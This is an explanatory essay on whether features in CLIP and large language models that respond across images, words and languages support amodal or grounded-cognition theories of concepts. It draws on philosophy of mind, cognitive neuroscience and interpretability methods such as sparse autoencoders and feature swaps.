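# Multimodal and multilingual features as evidence for amodal concepts in neural networks

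## Concepts, modalities and features: what the debate is about

Multimodal and multilingual features are parts of an artificial neural network that respond to the same thing in different forms, such as a photograph of it, a drawing, its printed name or a sentence about it in another language. They occur in networks that match images with captions and in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Engineers study them to find out how such networks work. The features also interest philosophers and psychologists, who have disagreed for decades about what human concepts consist of, because a part of a network that responds similarly to a picture and a word looks like evidence in that dispute.

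A concept, as the term is used here, is a mental representation of a category, an individual or a property. A thinker uses it in thought and can apply it rightly or wrongly. Someone who mistakes a crab for a spider, for example, has misapplied the concept SPIDER (philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals).

Suppose that a photograph of a spider, the printed word "spider" and the French word "araignée" all activate one part of a network. OpenAI found a unit much like this in CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with their captions. The unit responds to pictures of spiders, to images of the word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The French word is hypothetical, but *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes another CLIP unit that responds to images of "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias".

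Whether this evidence shows that the network has the concept SPIDER, in a form that belongs neither to sight nor to any language, depends on what a concept in that form would be. People were arguing about this long before anyone could look inside a neural network.

### Amodal symbols and perceptual representations

The dispute about human concepts is about their format, the kind of code in which the mind stores and uses what it knows. A map and a list of sentences can hold the same facts about a town, but they have different parts and combine them differently. Both camps accept that people have concepts, and that much of what people know about spiders, for example, came in through the senses.

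Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view that the code is amodal, meaning that it belongs to no modality, or channel of input, such as vision or hearing. An amodal symbol works much like a word. The shape of the word "spider" does not resemble a spider, and the word combines with other words by rules that depend on its form. On this view, perception translates the outside world into symbols, thinking transforms the symbols, and action translates the result back. The view easily explains how people can build endlessly many new thoughts out of old parts, since it takes the parts to be symbols that combine freely. People's ability to think about democracy and truth, which have no look, sound or smell, also supports the view.

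Grounded cognition is the rival view that concepts reuse the states of perception, action and emotion. According to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and others, thinking about a hammer re-runs parts of the brain activity that occurred while seeing, holding and swinging hammers, usually without the thinker noticing. The representation is modal because it keeps the format of the systems that produced it. Few defenders now hold that every thought re-runs experience in full detail, and weaker versions allow for schematic representations in which several senses have already merged. Some amodalists have also moderated their position, granting that a concept needs accompanying sensory content to be of much use in dealing with the world.

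Whether concepts are amodal is a separate question from whether they are innate. Martínez Manrique (2024), in *The Amodality of Language*, notes that one could hold that all concepts come from experience but end up amodal, or that people are born with representations in a perceptual format.

Martínez Manrique also takes up an old complaint that the word "amodal" only says what a concept is not. Barsalou has proposed two positive conditions: an amodal symbol relates arbitrarily to what it stands for, and it can perform the basic functions of thought without help from perception. Martínez Manrique doubts that arbitrariness distinguishes amodal symbols from perceptual ones. A memory of one particular dog, used to represent all dogs, is perceptual yet arbitrary, since another dog would have done as well. Fodor's amodal symbols, on the other hand, get their meaning from lawful causal links with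 things in the world, so which symbol stands for which property is not arbitrary. Martínez Manrique finds the second condition fair, and sharpens it by distinguishing how the mind stores a concept from how it uses one. The concept HORSE might be stored in an amodal format but used only through perceptual simulations, in which case the amodal part would do little more than trigger them. A case for amodal concepts therefore needs evidence about what a representation does, not only about what activates it.

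### Three criteria for telling them apart

To settle the dispute by experiment, researchers need a way to tell whether a representation is modal. The three main criteria in the literature are resemblance in structure, location in the brain, and the range of inputs to which a representation responds, and all three have problems.

On one criterion, a modal representation would resemble its object in structure (isomorphism) and an amodal one would not. A map has this kind of resemblance, since places close together on the ground are close together on paper. The criterion suits sight, where parts of an image can stand for parts of a scene, but it is hard to say what the parts of a smell would mirror. Sensory processing also discards and reworks much of the signal from its earliest stages, so perceptual representations may resemble things less than one would expect. Some candidates for amodal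 status also have this kind of structure. For example, the rough sense of number that people share with monkeys and pigeons seems to represent quantities as magnitudes on a scale. Barsalou's own formulation compares a concept with the perceptual state that produced it, rather than with the object itself. That is more plausible, but nobody can apply it without first knowing which brain states are perceptual.

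Under the criterion of neural location, a representation is modal if it lies in the brain areas used for perception and action. Both sides have evidence. Words for actions tend to activate motor areas, as grounded cognition predicts. In semantic dementia, which destroys tissue in the anterior temporal lobes, patients lose a concept in every modality at once. Someone who has lost DOG no longer knows how a dog looks, sounds or feels, though knowledge of the same features in related animals can survive. That pattern fits amodal symbols. But each side argues that the brain areas cited by the other only support the concept. Amodalists argue that activity merely spreads from the concept to the motor areas, or that the mind uses perception to help with certain tasks, while grounded theorists argue that the temporal lobes merely coordinate knowledge stored elsewhere. Neither side has an independent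 test for which activity is the concept and which is auxiliary. The criterion is also circular, since one cannot call an area perceptual without some prior account of what makes a representation perceptual.

Input specificity is the most important criterion for neural networks, because most findings about them concern inputs. The proposal is that a modal representation responds to one class of input, and an amodal representation responds uniformly to several. This criterion can't be used to tell amodal representations from multimodal ones, because both respond to many kinds of input. The dispute over the sense of number is an example. People make the same pattern of errors when they estimate how many dots they see and how many tones they hear, and they add dots to tones about as quickly as dots to dots. Some philosophers conclude that the sense of number is amodal. Others reply that it is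 a perceptual system that takes input from several senses, and that its errors grow with the size of the quantities, as perceptual errors typically do.

It would also count nearly every concept as amodal, simply because nearly every concept has a name and so responds to language as well as to its object. A looser version, which counts anything that responds to the senses as modal, would make everything modal, since all the information a person gets comes through the senses.

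This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer amodal concepts from the spider unit. Both a photograph and a word activate it, but that meets only the criterion of input specificity, and grounded theorists never claimed that a concept should respond to only one sense. Some philosophers prefer to replace the either/or question with questions of degree: how many modalities contribute to a representation, how much of their detail it retains, and what it can do without them. These questions are easier to study in networks than in brains, because an experimenter can record every activation in a network and change any of them.

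### Multimodal, supramodal, amodal, language-independent

Researchers and commentators often slide between four properties that need to be kept apart.

| Property | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | A response to, or origin in, more than one modality | The format, and whether one representation or several lie behind the response |
| Supramodal | One representation that serves several modalities, at a stage after their separate processing | Whether it retains perceptual detail in compressed form |
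| Amodal | A format that belongs to no modality; in the classical view, also arbitrary form and combination by rules | Whether it is innate or comes from experience |
| Language-independent | The same response to the same meaning in different languages | Whether any modality other than text plays a part |

A unit can respond to two kinds of thing without having a single representation of both. Goh and colleagues describe a neuron in an older image classifier, InceptionV1, that responds to cars and to the heads of cats. Closer inspection showed that it detects them as two unrelated things, not through a shared visual feature such as the slight resemblance between headlights and a cat's eyes. The spider unit could in principle work the same way, with one detector for spindly shapes and an unrelated one for a string of six letters. It would then be multimodal without being supramodal. Even a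 merged representation might still carry a compressed record that spiders are small, dark and many-legged, and to that extent it would not be amodal.

A feature's independence of language varies separately from its independence of modality. CLIP's units respond to some words in French, German, Spanish and Indonesian, but Goh and colleagues found no example in which the model connected a word in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese script with its meaning. The model recognised the script and activated the unit for the corresponding region of the world. Conversely, a feature can cover several languages while receiving only text. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite an "eye" feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the typed face ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. These inputs are very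 different to a person, but they all reach the model as text.

### What counts as a modality for a network

The survey *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022) defines a modality as a way of perceiving or expressing a natural phenomenon. It places modalities on a spectrum from raw ones close to a sensor, such as camera images, to abstract ones, such as words that a program extracts from recorded speech. This definition is a reasonable start, but it doesn't provide a way to count modalities.

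Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021), in *What is Multimodality?*, found that some researchers define modalities by the human senses and others by how the data encode information for the machine. The two definitions give different answers for a text file containing one sentence and a screenshot of the same sentence. A person reads both with the eyes, so they are one modality under the first definition. They are two under the second, because a machine receives character codes from the file and a grid of pixels from the screenshot, and needs very different processing to recover the sentence. Defining modalities by encoding can also make too many distinctions, since PNG and JPEG are different encodings of the same picture but few people would call them two modalities.

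Their own proposal defines modality relative to the task. A task is multimodal if its inputs or outputs come in different representations or consist of different types of basic unit. Two types of unit are different if there is no one-to-one mapping between them. On this account, the number of modalities can't be determined until the task is specified.

For the experiments on networks, three facts usually decide the matter:

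- the format of the input, which may be pixels, sound or text tokens (the words and fragments of words into which a language model's text is split);
- the encoder, the part of the network that processes the input first;
- the kind of data on which the network trained, since a model that trained on text alone had no second modality to learn from.

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and the spider unit sits in the image encoder, which receives both the photograph and the printed word as pixels. By format and encoder, the two inputs belong to one modality, so the unit does not show that the network has joined two senses. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that when they describe a neuron as responding to text, they mean that the model reads words in images. They find the agreement between the image encoder and the text encoder less interesting, because CLIP is trained to produce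 it. The unit's response to both inputs still needs explaining, since the letters of "spider" look nothing like a spider, and the inputs might count as different modalities under the task-relative definition.

Two languages written as text are one modality under all three definitions. English and French are both text, they reach a language model as tokens from one vocabulary, and the same layers process them. The task-relative definition seems to give the same result. Pictures of cats carry different information from pictures of dogs, yet Parcalabescu and colleagues treat them as one modality because both consist of edges and textures. The same reasoning plausibly applies to French and English sentences. So a feature that responds to "spider" and "araignée" in typed text is evidence of independence from a particular language, but not from a modality. A recording of a French speaker saying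 "araignée" would be a different modality from the typed word if it reaches the network as sound.

### Neurons, features and how to study them

So far, "part of a network" has referred to two different things. One is the neuron, a single unit with one activation value for each input or, in a language model, for each position in the text. The spider unit is neuron 244 in the next-to-last layer of one version of CLIP. Neurons are convenient to study because researchers can look at the images that activate them most strongly. But a network can distinguish things for which it has no neuron. Researchers at OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and supposed that the information lay in a direction or in some more complicated shape.

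A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's possible states. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its state at any moment is a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, where each neuron is one axis. A direction can run at any angle to the axes, so it can draw on many neurons at once. The feature is active to the extent that the point lies far along that direction. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has axes. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use that room to represent more features than they have neurons, which would explain why a single neuron often responds to unrelated things.

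To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their autoencoder approximates each state x of the layer as

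x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f(x) is the strength of that feature, which is zero or greater. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the total strength of all active features. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, which makes the sum sparse. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active at any one token. For a sentence like "Is that spider poisonous?", one might hope to find only a feature for spiders, one for poison, one for questions, and a few others.

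The best-known result of this work is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reports that the feature responds to the bridge's name in English and to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on text.

The dictionaries left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations unexplained, and about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. There is also no agreed standard for a good dictionary. Naming the features takes further judgement. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes on the paper, objects to naming features after their strongest examples, because the text that activates the bridge feature usually has nothing to do with that bridge.

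For a feature to be named after the bridge, Beckmann and Queloz first require sensitivity, meaning that the feature is active when the bridge comes up, and then specificity, meaning that it reaches its highest values only when the bridge comes up. Without specificity, it might be a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. The bridge feature passes both tests, at least in its upper range, but it could still be correlated with the bridge without affecting what the model does.

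Experimenters can test whether a feature has a causal role by amplifying, deleting or swapping its activation inside the network and observing how the output changes. When experimenters fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its own physical form by claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This establishes a causal role, but under conditions that never arise in ordinary use. In the spider case, a swap would provide stronger evidence. Suppose a French text mentions "araignée" and asks how many legs the animal has. If replacing the spider feature with an ant feature taken from English text changes the answer from eight to six, then the model is using the same features in both languages.

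Concepts also have to allow for mistakes. Beckmann and Queloz think features can meet this condition because training selects internal states for their effects. They argue that this selection gives the states functions, so activating for the wrong thing counts as an error. The argument is reasonable, but it does not settle what function a given feature has. When the spider neuron responds to Spider-Man, it may be misrepresenting him as a spider, or it may represent something broader than spiders, in which case the response is correct.

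A language model's last step turns the state of its final layer into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the next word. The logit lens applies the same step to a middle layer to show which words score highest there. For example, the next word in a French sentence about an animal that spins webs might be "araignée". If "spider" scores highest in the middle layers and "araignée" only in the last few, the model seems to have passed through a state close to the English word before producing the French one. But the lens can only output tokens, so even a state that represented spiders in no particular language would come out as some word, probably an English one if most of the training text was English.

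### Three readings of the spider

On the amodal reading, the shared feature is a symbol for spiders in a format that belongs to no modality, and the network can combine it with other symbols to represent new things. On the grounded reading, it is the multimodal representation that grounded-cognition theorists would expect, a summary that retains traces of the pictures and words it was formed from. On the statistical reading, it records that certain pixel patterns and certain words occur together, and calling it a concept adds nothing to that description.

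## The case that shared features are amodal symbols

The amodal reading's idea of a symbol comes from Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor proposed that people think in an inner code that has a grammar. Someone who believes that spiders bite has an inner sentence with that meaning, made up of a symbol for spiders and a symbol for biting. When a person thinks, some of these sentences cause others, and the process depends only on their form. A pocket calculator works similarly, since it adds by rearranging digits, regardless of what they count.

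The code is separate from English and every other spoken language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor argued for it partly on the grounds that nobody can learn a spoken language without already having an inner one. A child who learns the word "spider" must work out that it applies to spiders, and Fodor thought this required a prior way to represent them. He took the inner language to be shared by all humans. His argument about learning does not carry over to neural networks, which start training with random weights and no code. Anyone who attributes amodal symbols to a network has to claim that training produced them.

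Fodor also denied that pictures alone could express beliefs, which are true or false. He argued that a picture of a man climbing a hill could equally well show him sliding down it, so the picture is neither true nor false unless something else specifies that he is climbing. Philosophers now widely dispute the claim that pictures cannot be true or false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*).

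Symbols would also explain why anyone who can think that the spider frightened the cat can also think that the cat frightened the spider. On Fodor's view, both thoughts contain the same symbols in a different order. Zenon Pylyshyn, who developed the comparison between thinking and computing in 1984, shared this view. A symbol for spiders stays the same whether a glimpse, a word or a tickle on the neck brought it to mind. Features that respond across formats seem to have this property, though it is only part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn required of a symbol.

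### The defence against perceptual theories

In the 2000s the grounded view became nearly a consensus in psychology and neuroscience. Machery (2016), in *The amodal brain and the offloading hypothesis*, argues that this view is wrong. He concedes that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a perceptual code, but thinks experiments can still make progress if several kinds of evidence agree.

One kind of evidence comes from tasks that involve switching between senses. If thinking about the colour of a fire engine reactivates the visual system, and thinking about the sound of a motorbike reactivates the auditory system, then switching between these thoughts should be harder than switching between thoughts of two sounds. When it is no harder, Machery infers that the task uses amodal representations. His main example is the sense of number. He cites findings on adults and an experiment in which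 two-day-old babies heard sequences of four sounds and afterwards preferred to look at four objects rather than twelve.

Other evidence comes from people with blindness or brain damage. Marina Bedny and colleagues found that words associated with motion produce very similar brain activity in sighted people and in people blind from birth. If understanding these words meant re-running the sight of motion, the two groups should differ. Some patients with apraxia, an impairment in using objects such as tools, can no longer use certain objects but still recognise them. Other patients can use objects they no longer recognise. These cases are hard to explain if the concept HAMMER is just a re-run of hammering.

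These findings are evidence against versions of the grounded view that tie a concept to one sense or to movement. The evidence is weaker against versions in which a concept draws on many sources and can survive the loss of one. For example, people blind from birth can hear and feel things move, and a patient who cannot use a hammer has still seen hammers.

Amodalists also need to explain why perceptual and motor areas become active when people think. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008 that the activity may be a by-product. For example, areas involved in handling objects become active when people name tools, but patients with damage to those areas can still name tools. Raia (2023), in *An analysis of conceptual ambiguities in the debate on the format of concepts*, objects that the by-product account fits any result. When researchers disrupted the motor cortex with magnetic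 pulses, people's processing of word meanings changed, which looks like evidence that the motor cortex contributes to meaning. But Mahon and Caramazza can reply that activity also flows back from motor areas to the areas that process words. Raia argues that no finding could count against them unless they explain why activity should flow in either direction.

Machery himself doubts that by-products explain everything, because low-level perceptual features influence performance on conceptual tasks. For example, people use simple visual cues in an equation's layout to work out its structure. He proposes that concepts are amodal but that people often offload part of a task onto perception, either because the concept lacks the necessary detail or because looking is quicker. Raia replies that this draws an arbitrary line. Machery defines a concept as the body of knowledge that people use by default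 in higher thinking. If perceptual representations help to solve conceptual tasks, it is unclear why they should not belong to the concept. Machery could answer that people retrieve the amodal part by default and the perceptual part only when the context calls for it, but Raia points out that this would need separate evidence.

Machery is a critic of perceptual theories, but his blog post *Neo-empiricism* welcomes their revival because it pushes amodal theorists to specify their views and provide evidence for them. Neural networks could be a new source of that evidence.

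### Concept cells in the human brain

The closest human counterpart to the spider unit is a type of neuron, now often called a concept cell, that Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005. They recorded from electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a brain region important for memory, in people with epilepsy. The most famous cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name, but not to other names, as OpenAI recounts. In 2009 the same group reported cells that also responded to a person's spoken name, so these cells, unlike the spider unit, responded to input from more than one sense.

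When OpenAI announced its findings on CLIP, it said its researchers were surprised that many categories of CLIP neuron resembled those in the medial temporal lobe, including neurons for emotions, animals and famous people. They suggested that abstraction may be a common mechanism of artificial and natural vision. This claim concerns how far a neuron's response generalises and does not establish the format of the representation.

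Concept cells also fire for associated people, so a cell that responds to one actor may respond to a colleague from the same television series. OpenAI describes the cells as responding to clusters of concepts around a common theme, which also fits a unit that responds to both spiders and Spider-Man. This is awkward for the amodal reading because a symbol for one actor, like the actor's name, should not also stand for the actor's colleagues. The cell might instead encode which people go together, or it might be one part of a larger pattern that identifies the individual. Recordings can't distinguish between these possibilities because they show what a cell responds to, but not what would change if it fell silent.

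### From a shared feature to a symbol

Experimenters can make the inference more carefully with networks, because they can test each step. For the spider, it would run as follows.

1. One internal state of the network responds to spiders in many formats, such as photographs, drawings, print and speech.
2. The state is specific to spiders.
3. The state causes what the network does when spiders are the topic.
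4. The best explanation of these facts is that the state is a vehicle that belongs to no format. (A vehicle is whatever carries a meaning, as ink carries the meaning of a written word.)

The conclusion is that the network has an amodal symbol for spiders.

This argument is partly a reconstruction. Beckmann and Queloz defend something close to the first three premises and conclude that features are functional analogues of concepts. They distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. The lowest is conceptual understanding, in which a model uses one representation for different manifestations of a thing, such as different phrasings, different languages, or text and images. At the next level, the model connects features to form facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. At the highest, it finds principles that unify many facts. Their case for conceptual understanding depends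 on what a feature connects and causes, so it would still hold if the feature turned out to have a partly perceptual format.

Anthropic's wording is closer to Fodor's. It takes features shared by several languages as evidence of "conceptual universality", and describes an abstract space where thinking can happen before the model translates the result into a particular language. But a shared space need not contain symbols with a grammar, and text in several languages is still one modality. A follower of Fodor would have to add the fourth premise to these claims. Even if that premise is true, a full defence of Fodor's view would also require showing that the states combine by rules.

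### Testing the first three premises

A language model trained to predict what comes next can be expected to develop one state for many forms of a thing, because similar words tend to follow "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco". Beckmann and Queloz argue that the model predicts better if it treats such inputs alike, and that it will learn to separate two things only if the distinction improves its predictions. Some of the resulting groups are broad. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to descriptions or images of trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, apparently because all are ways of getting from one place to another.

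Showing that there is exactly one state is harder. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that sparse autoencoders sometimes split a feature into several narrower ones, or let one feature absorb cases that belong to another. A spider feature in a small dictionary might become separate features for tarantulas and house spiders in a larger one. A concept may also extend over several layers. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, cites an experiment in which researchers transferred the trained layers of a network to a new task. Keeping only some of the middle layers fixed gave worse results than keeping all of them fixed, which suggests that neighbouring layers had learned to work together. The first premise is therefore most secure as a claim about a feature at one layer, found with one dictionary. Fodor's theory would require the symbol to be a real part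 of the network's processing, not just a convenient way for researchers to divide it up.

The premise about specificity has a technical problem and a philosophical one. The technical problem comes from superposition, in which feature directions are not quite perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Even an ideal spider feature would respond weakly to some things unrelated to spiders, so researchers have to decide how strong a response must be to count.

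The philosophical problem is that examples do not determine a concept. Räz discusses a network that learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. Researchers concluded that it had also learned the concept AIRPLANE, because the parts of images that most activated one unit matched the regions a separate program had labelled as planes. Räz objects that the program could choose only from a fixed list of labels, and the right one may have been missing. The network might be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. More photographs of planes would not distinguish the two possibilities if they all showed such a tube.

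The printed word "airplane" doesn't look like a shiny tube, so a unit that responds to both pictures and words is unlikely to be tracking a purely visual property. But the spider unit, for example, could still have two unrelated triggers, or it could track something broader than spiders, such as things that frighten people. Räz recommends combining several methods and using artificial data. For the spider unit, researchers could generate pictures of friendly spiders, frightening snakes and spindly machines, and test whether it responds to the animal, the frightening quality or the shape.

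Räz also distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes connections such as a cat being an animal and usually having fur. Two concepts can apply to the same things but differ in their connections. According to Beckmann and Queloz, language models encode some of these connections. When a feature for cats is active, later processing can add features for mammals, fur and pointed ears. A unit that led to features for pilots and runways would be a better candidate for AIRPLANE than one that led to features for pipes. This test covers a unit's effects as well as its causes, so it also bears on the premise about causes.

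That premise matters because any model that compresses its training data efficiently will contain internal variables that correlate with things in the world, and a sceptic can deny that correlation alone makes a variable about anything. Beckmann and Queloz accept this point and, following recent work in philosophy, require that a representation play a causal part in the model's behaviour and that the model use it in a way that explains the model's success. They think the steering of the Golden Gate Bridge feature meets this standard. But the most striking effect of the steering was a false answer, so it is weak evidence that the feature helps the model get things right.

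An actual swap of features provided better evidence. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, then replaced its internal features for Texas with features for California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, California's capital, as one would expect if the model normally uses these features to find the capital. But the experiment used only text. To support the amodal reading, a swap should also work across formats, so that features taken from a photograph change the answer to a question in text.

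The premise also needs a qualification, because a spider feature may be one cause of a network's spider-related behaviour but is unlikely to be the only one. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that models use many mechanisms in parallel, including shallow ones such as memorised word sequences. For example, a model could complete "itsy bitsy" with "spider" without using a spider feature.

### From shared response to shared format

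Suppose the first three premises are true. The main objection to the fourth is that the formats a state responds to don't determine the format of the state itself. Imagine an archivist who fetches the same photograph of a spider whenever a visitor says "spider", writes "araignée" or draws eight legs on a slip of paper. The photograph is pictorial even though spoken and written words can also retrieve it.

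Raia makes the objection about human concepts, arguing that reading the numeral 3 and seeing three apples may well produce the same brain activity, but that this does not make THREE amodal. Raia thinks such convergence may even favour the grounded view, which explains number in terms of concrete experience. Brain areas related to finger movement become active when people do arithmetic with their hands still, as if counting on their fingers.

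Machery offers the best reply. Grounded theorists used to claim that their view was simpler because it explained thought with the systems people already need for perception and action. They lose that advantage if they add multimodal systems that behave just like amodal ones. They also need to explain how an experiment could tell the two kinds of system apart, and Machery argues that they have not done so.

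Raia answers that neither kind of system is simpler by default, since one could equally complain that amodal systems mimic multimodal ones. He also thinks that grounded theorists should refuse Machery's challenge because it assumes that a perceptual system must respond to only one sense. Raia seems right about simplicity, and the argument from simplicity is even weaker for networks. Psychologists use simplicity to choose between mechanisms that nobody can inspect in full, but researchers can directly investigate what information a network's state keeps.

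An amodalist has another reply about single features. At any moment, the strength of a spider feature is one number. One number can track a quantity, as the height of the column in a thermometer tracks temperature, but it has no parts that could correspond to legs, hair and a dark body. The feature therefore can't be a picture of a spider, and in that respect it is more like a word.

But a feature rarely acts alone. Beckmann and Queloz describe how different cats fall in one region of a layer's space because they all strongly activate features such as furriness and pointed ears. A grounded theorist could say that the concept CAT is this whole pattern, including its traces of how cats look, and that the cat feature is only a label for it. To test this, an experimenter could suppress the features for appearance at that layer and all later ones, leave the cat feature active, and ask questions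 unrelated to looks, such as whether cats are mammals. If the model still answered correctly, the cat feature would be functioning as a symbol without help from perceptual features. If it failed on these questions but not on other kinds, there would be a strong case that the traces of appearance are part of the concept.

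## The grounded-cognition reading of the same features

On the grounded reading, the spider unit is just what we would expect in a system that builds its concepts from perception. The main theory behind this reading comes from *Perceptual symbol systems* (Barsalou, 1999), which replies to an old objection that perception can supply only recordings, and recordings are not concepts. A photograph of a picnic registers the light at each point of the scene without classifying anything as a table or a watermelon, and a photograph of snow cannot combine with a photograph of a ball to form the concept SNOWBALL. Barsalou accepts that recordings alone are not enough, and describes how a brain could turn perceptual states into something that classifies, infers and combines.

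### From perception to simulators

Suppose a child watches a spider cross a wall. Neurons in the child's visual system respond to the spider's shape, colour, movement and position. When the child attends to one aspect, such as the legs, the brain stores a record of which neurons were active for that aspect and little about the rest. Barsalou calls this record a perceptual symbol. It is not a mental picture, and the child need not be conscious of it.

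A record of only part of a perceptual state can be quite general. Barsalou argues that some visual neurons may respond to stripes however many there are, so a record of their activity doesn't specify a number. He is replying to critics who had argued that a picture of a tiger must show a definite number of stripes, whereas a person's idea of a tiger may not. Similarly, three detectors for lines of any length and three for corners of any angle could together represent triangles in general. This weakens the amodalist's argument that a feature with a single strength can't be a picture of a spider. Barsalou would agree that it can't, but he only requires a perceptual symbol to record part of what happens in perception.

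Over time the child sees more spiders, feels one run across a hand and is frightened by another. Barsalou counts touch, movement, emotion and even mental operations such as comparing as sources of perceptual symbols. Related records form a frame that preserves how things fit together in space and time. The frame lets the brain partly reactivate the sensory and motor areas that were active before, and so simulate a spider that is not there. Barsalou calls the whole arrangement a simulator and identifies it with the concept. A simulator can produce endless simulations, such as a spider in a web or a spider in the bath, and each is one way of thinking about spiders. Simulations are always partial and often distorted.

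On this theory, something belongs to a category if the simulator for that category can produce a satisfactory simulation of it. Simulations also support inference by filling in what the thinker can't currently perceive. Words become linked to simulators, so hearing "spider" can start a simulation. Simulators also combine to form new thoughts.

Barsalou argues that amodal symbols would be redundant in such a system. If a symbol for dogs has meaning only because it calls up perceptual memories of dogs, then those memories could represent dogs without the symbol. A defender of amodal symbols has to show that they do something perceptual memories can't. Barsalou's theory of simulators is meant to show that there is no such thing, but it does so only in outline. He leaves open how the brain measures the fit between a simulation and an object, which would determine whether someone who calls a crab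 a spider has made a mistake.

### How much of thought is perceptual

The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends a related view called concept empiricism. He holds that a concept is a representation derived from perception that we can call up in working memory to stand for a category.

*Empiricism and Vehicles of Thought* (2020) classifies such views by whether they concern all thoughts or only some, and whether they take those thoughts to consist entirely or only partly of percepts. It places Prinz with Hume and Locke in the strongest position, that all thoughts consist entirely of percepts, and adds that Barsalou "at times" joins them. But in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* (2016), Barsalou denies that concepts reduce to sensory and motor representations, and says that abstraction and language also contribute to them. He rejects the label "neo-empiricist" because he thinks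 evolution has shaped the brain to expect important categories such as food and tools. His *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* (2020) describes cognition as emerging from classic cognitive processes interacting with the modalities, the body and the environment.

These distinctions affect how much researchers could conclude from a single network feature. If the spider feature carried traces of pictures, and this made it partly perceptual, that would establish only the weakest of the four positions for networks, that some thoughts consist partly of percepts. To support Prinz's position, researchers would have to show this, and more, for every feature the network uses in thinking. A single feature used in thinking that had no perceptual content would count against Prinz's view as applied to networks. It would also surprise Barsalou, who sees no evidence that such symbols exist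 in the brain.

### Convergence zones and hubs

A simulator has to tie together records from different senses. Barsalou explains how using convergence zones, which the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 1989. These are brain areas that receive signals from several regions and can send signals back. When the child sees the spider, neurons in a nearby zone register which visual detectors are active together. Zones further along link these patterns to patterns from touch, hearing and speech. Later, the word "spider" can activate the neurons in a zone, which then partly reactivate the visual detectors.

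Researchers disagree about what a convergence zone contains. In a passage that Barsalou quotes, Damasio describes the zones as "uninformed as to the content" of the representations they help to reconstruct. Such a zone works like an index entry, which gives a passage's location but not its content. Others, including Jeffrey Binder and Barsalou himself, think the zones hold compressed perceptual information. In Barsalou's version, neurons for similar things lie close together, so their arrangement carries information about what a thing, such as a spider, is like. Binder allows that some of these representations may become so abstract that they turn into amodal symbols.

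The first idea is awkward for both sides. An index entry for spiders would be about as arbitrary as a word, which seems to suit the amodalist, but it could do nothing without the perceptual records it points to. Martínez Manrique considers this situation, in which the amodal part merely triggers perceptual simulations, inconsequential for amodalism.

The hub-and-spoke model of Karalyn Patterson and colleagues (2007) has a similar structure. Its spokes are regions that each represent one kind of information, such as how things look or sound. They all connect to a hub in the anterior temporal lobes, which represents how similar things are in meaning when the different kinds of information are taken together. A spider and a spider's web look nothing alike, for example, and a money spider looks little like a tarantula, so no single spoke could sort all three correctly. (The semantic hub hypothesis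 about language models borrows the idea.)

The model was meant to explain why semantic dementia destroys whole concepts. Machery argues that if knowledge were spread over perceptual systems, as grounded theories claim, damage should remove one kind of knowledge across all concepts, so that a patient might forget how dogs, apples and hammers look but remember how they sound. Damage to a hub better explains the loss of whole concepts. However, grounded theorists can accept the hub and deny that it is amodal, since a store of compressed perceptual information would produce the same losses.

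### Why a shared response is no surprise

A neuron in a convergence zone connects different kinds of input, so it would respond to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and perhaps the feeling of a spider's legs on skin. A unit that responds to both picture and word is therefore no more surprising on the grounded view than on the amodal one.

A unit that responds to both words and pictures could even lie outside a convergence zone, in an area that represents a single modality. In some brain-imaging experiments, researchers present the spoken word "dog" and a picture of a dog, look for areas that carry information about the concept in both cases, and conclude that those areas contain amodal symbols. Barsalou objects that the word and the picture could both activate a visual area that represents how dogs move. He adds that when the neuroscientist Alex Martin asked colleagues what they meant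 by "amodal", they overwhelmingly meant "multimodal".

The same objection applies to CLIP. The printed word "spider" might activate a record of what spiders look like, just as a photograph does. This reading is natural because the image encoder computes everything from pixels.

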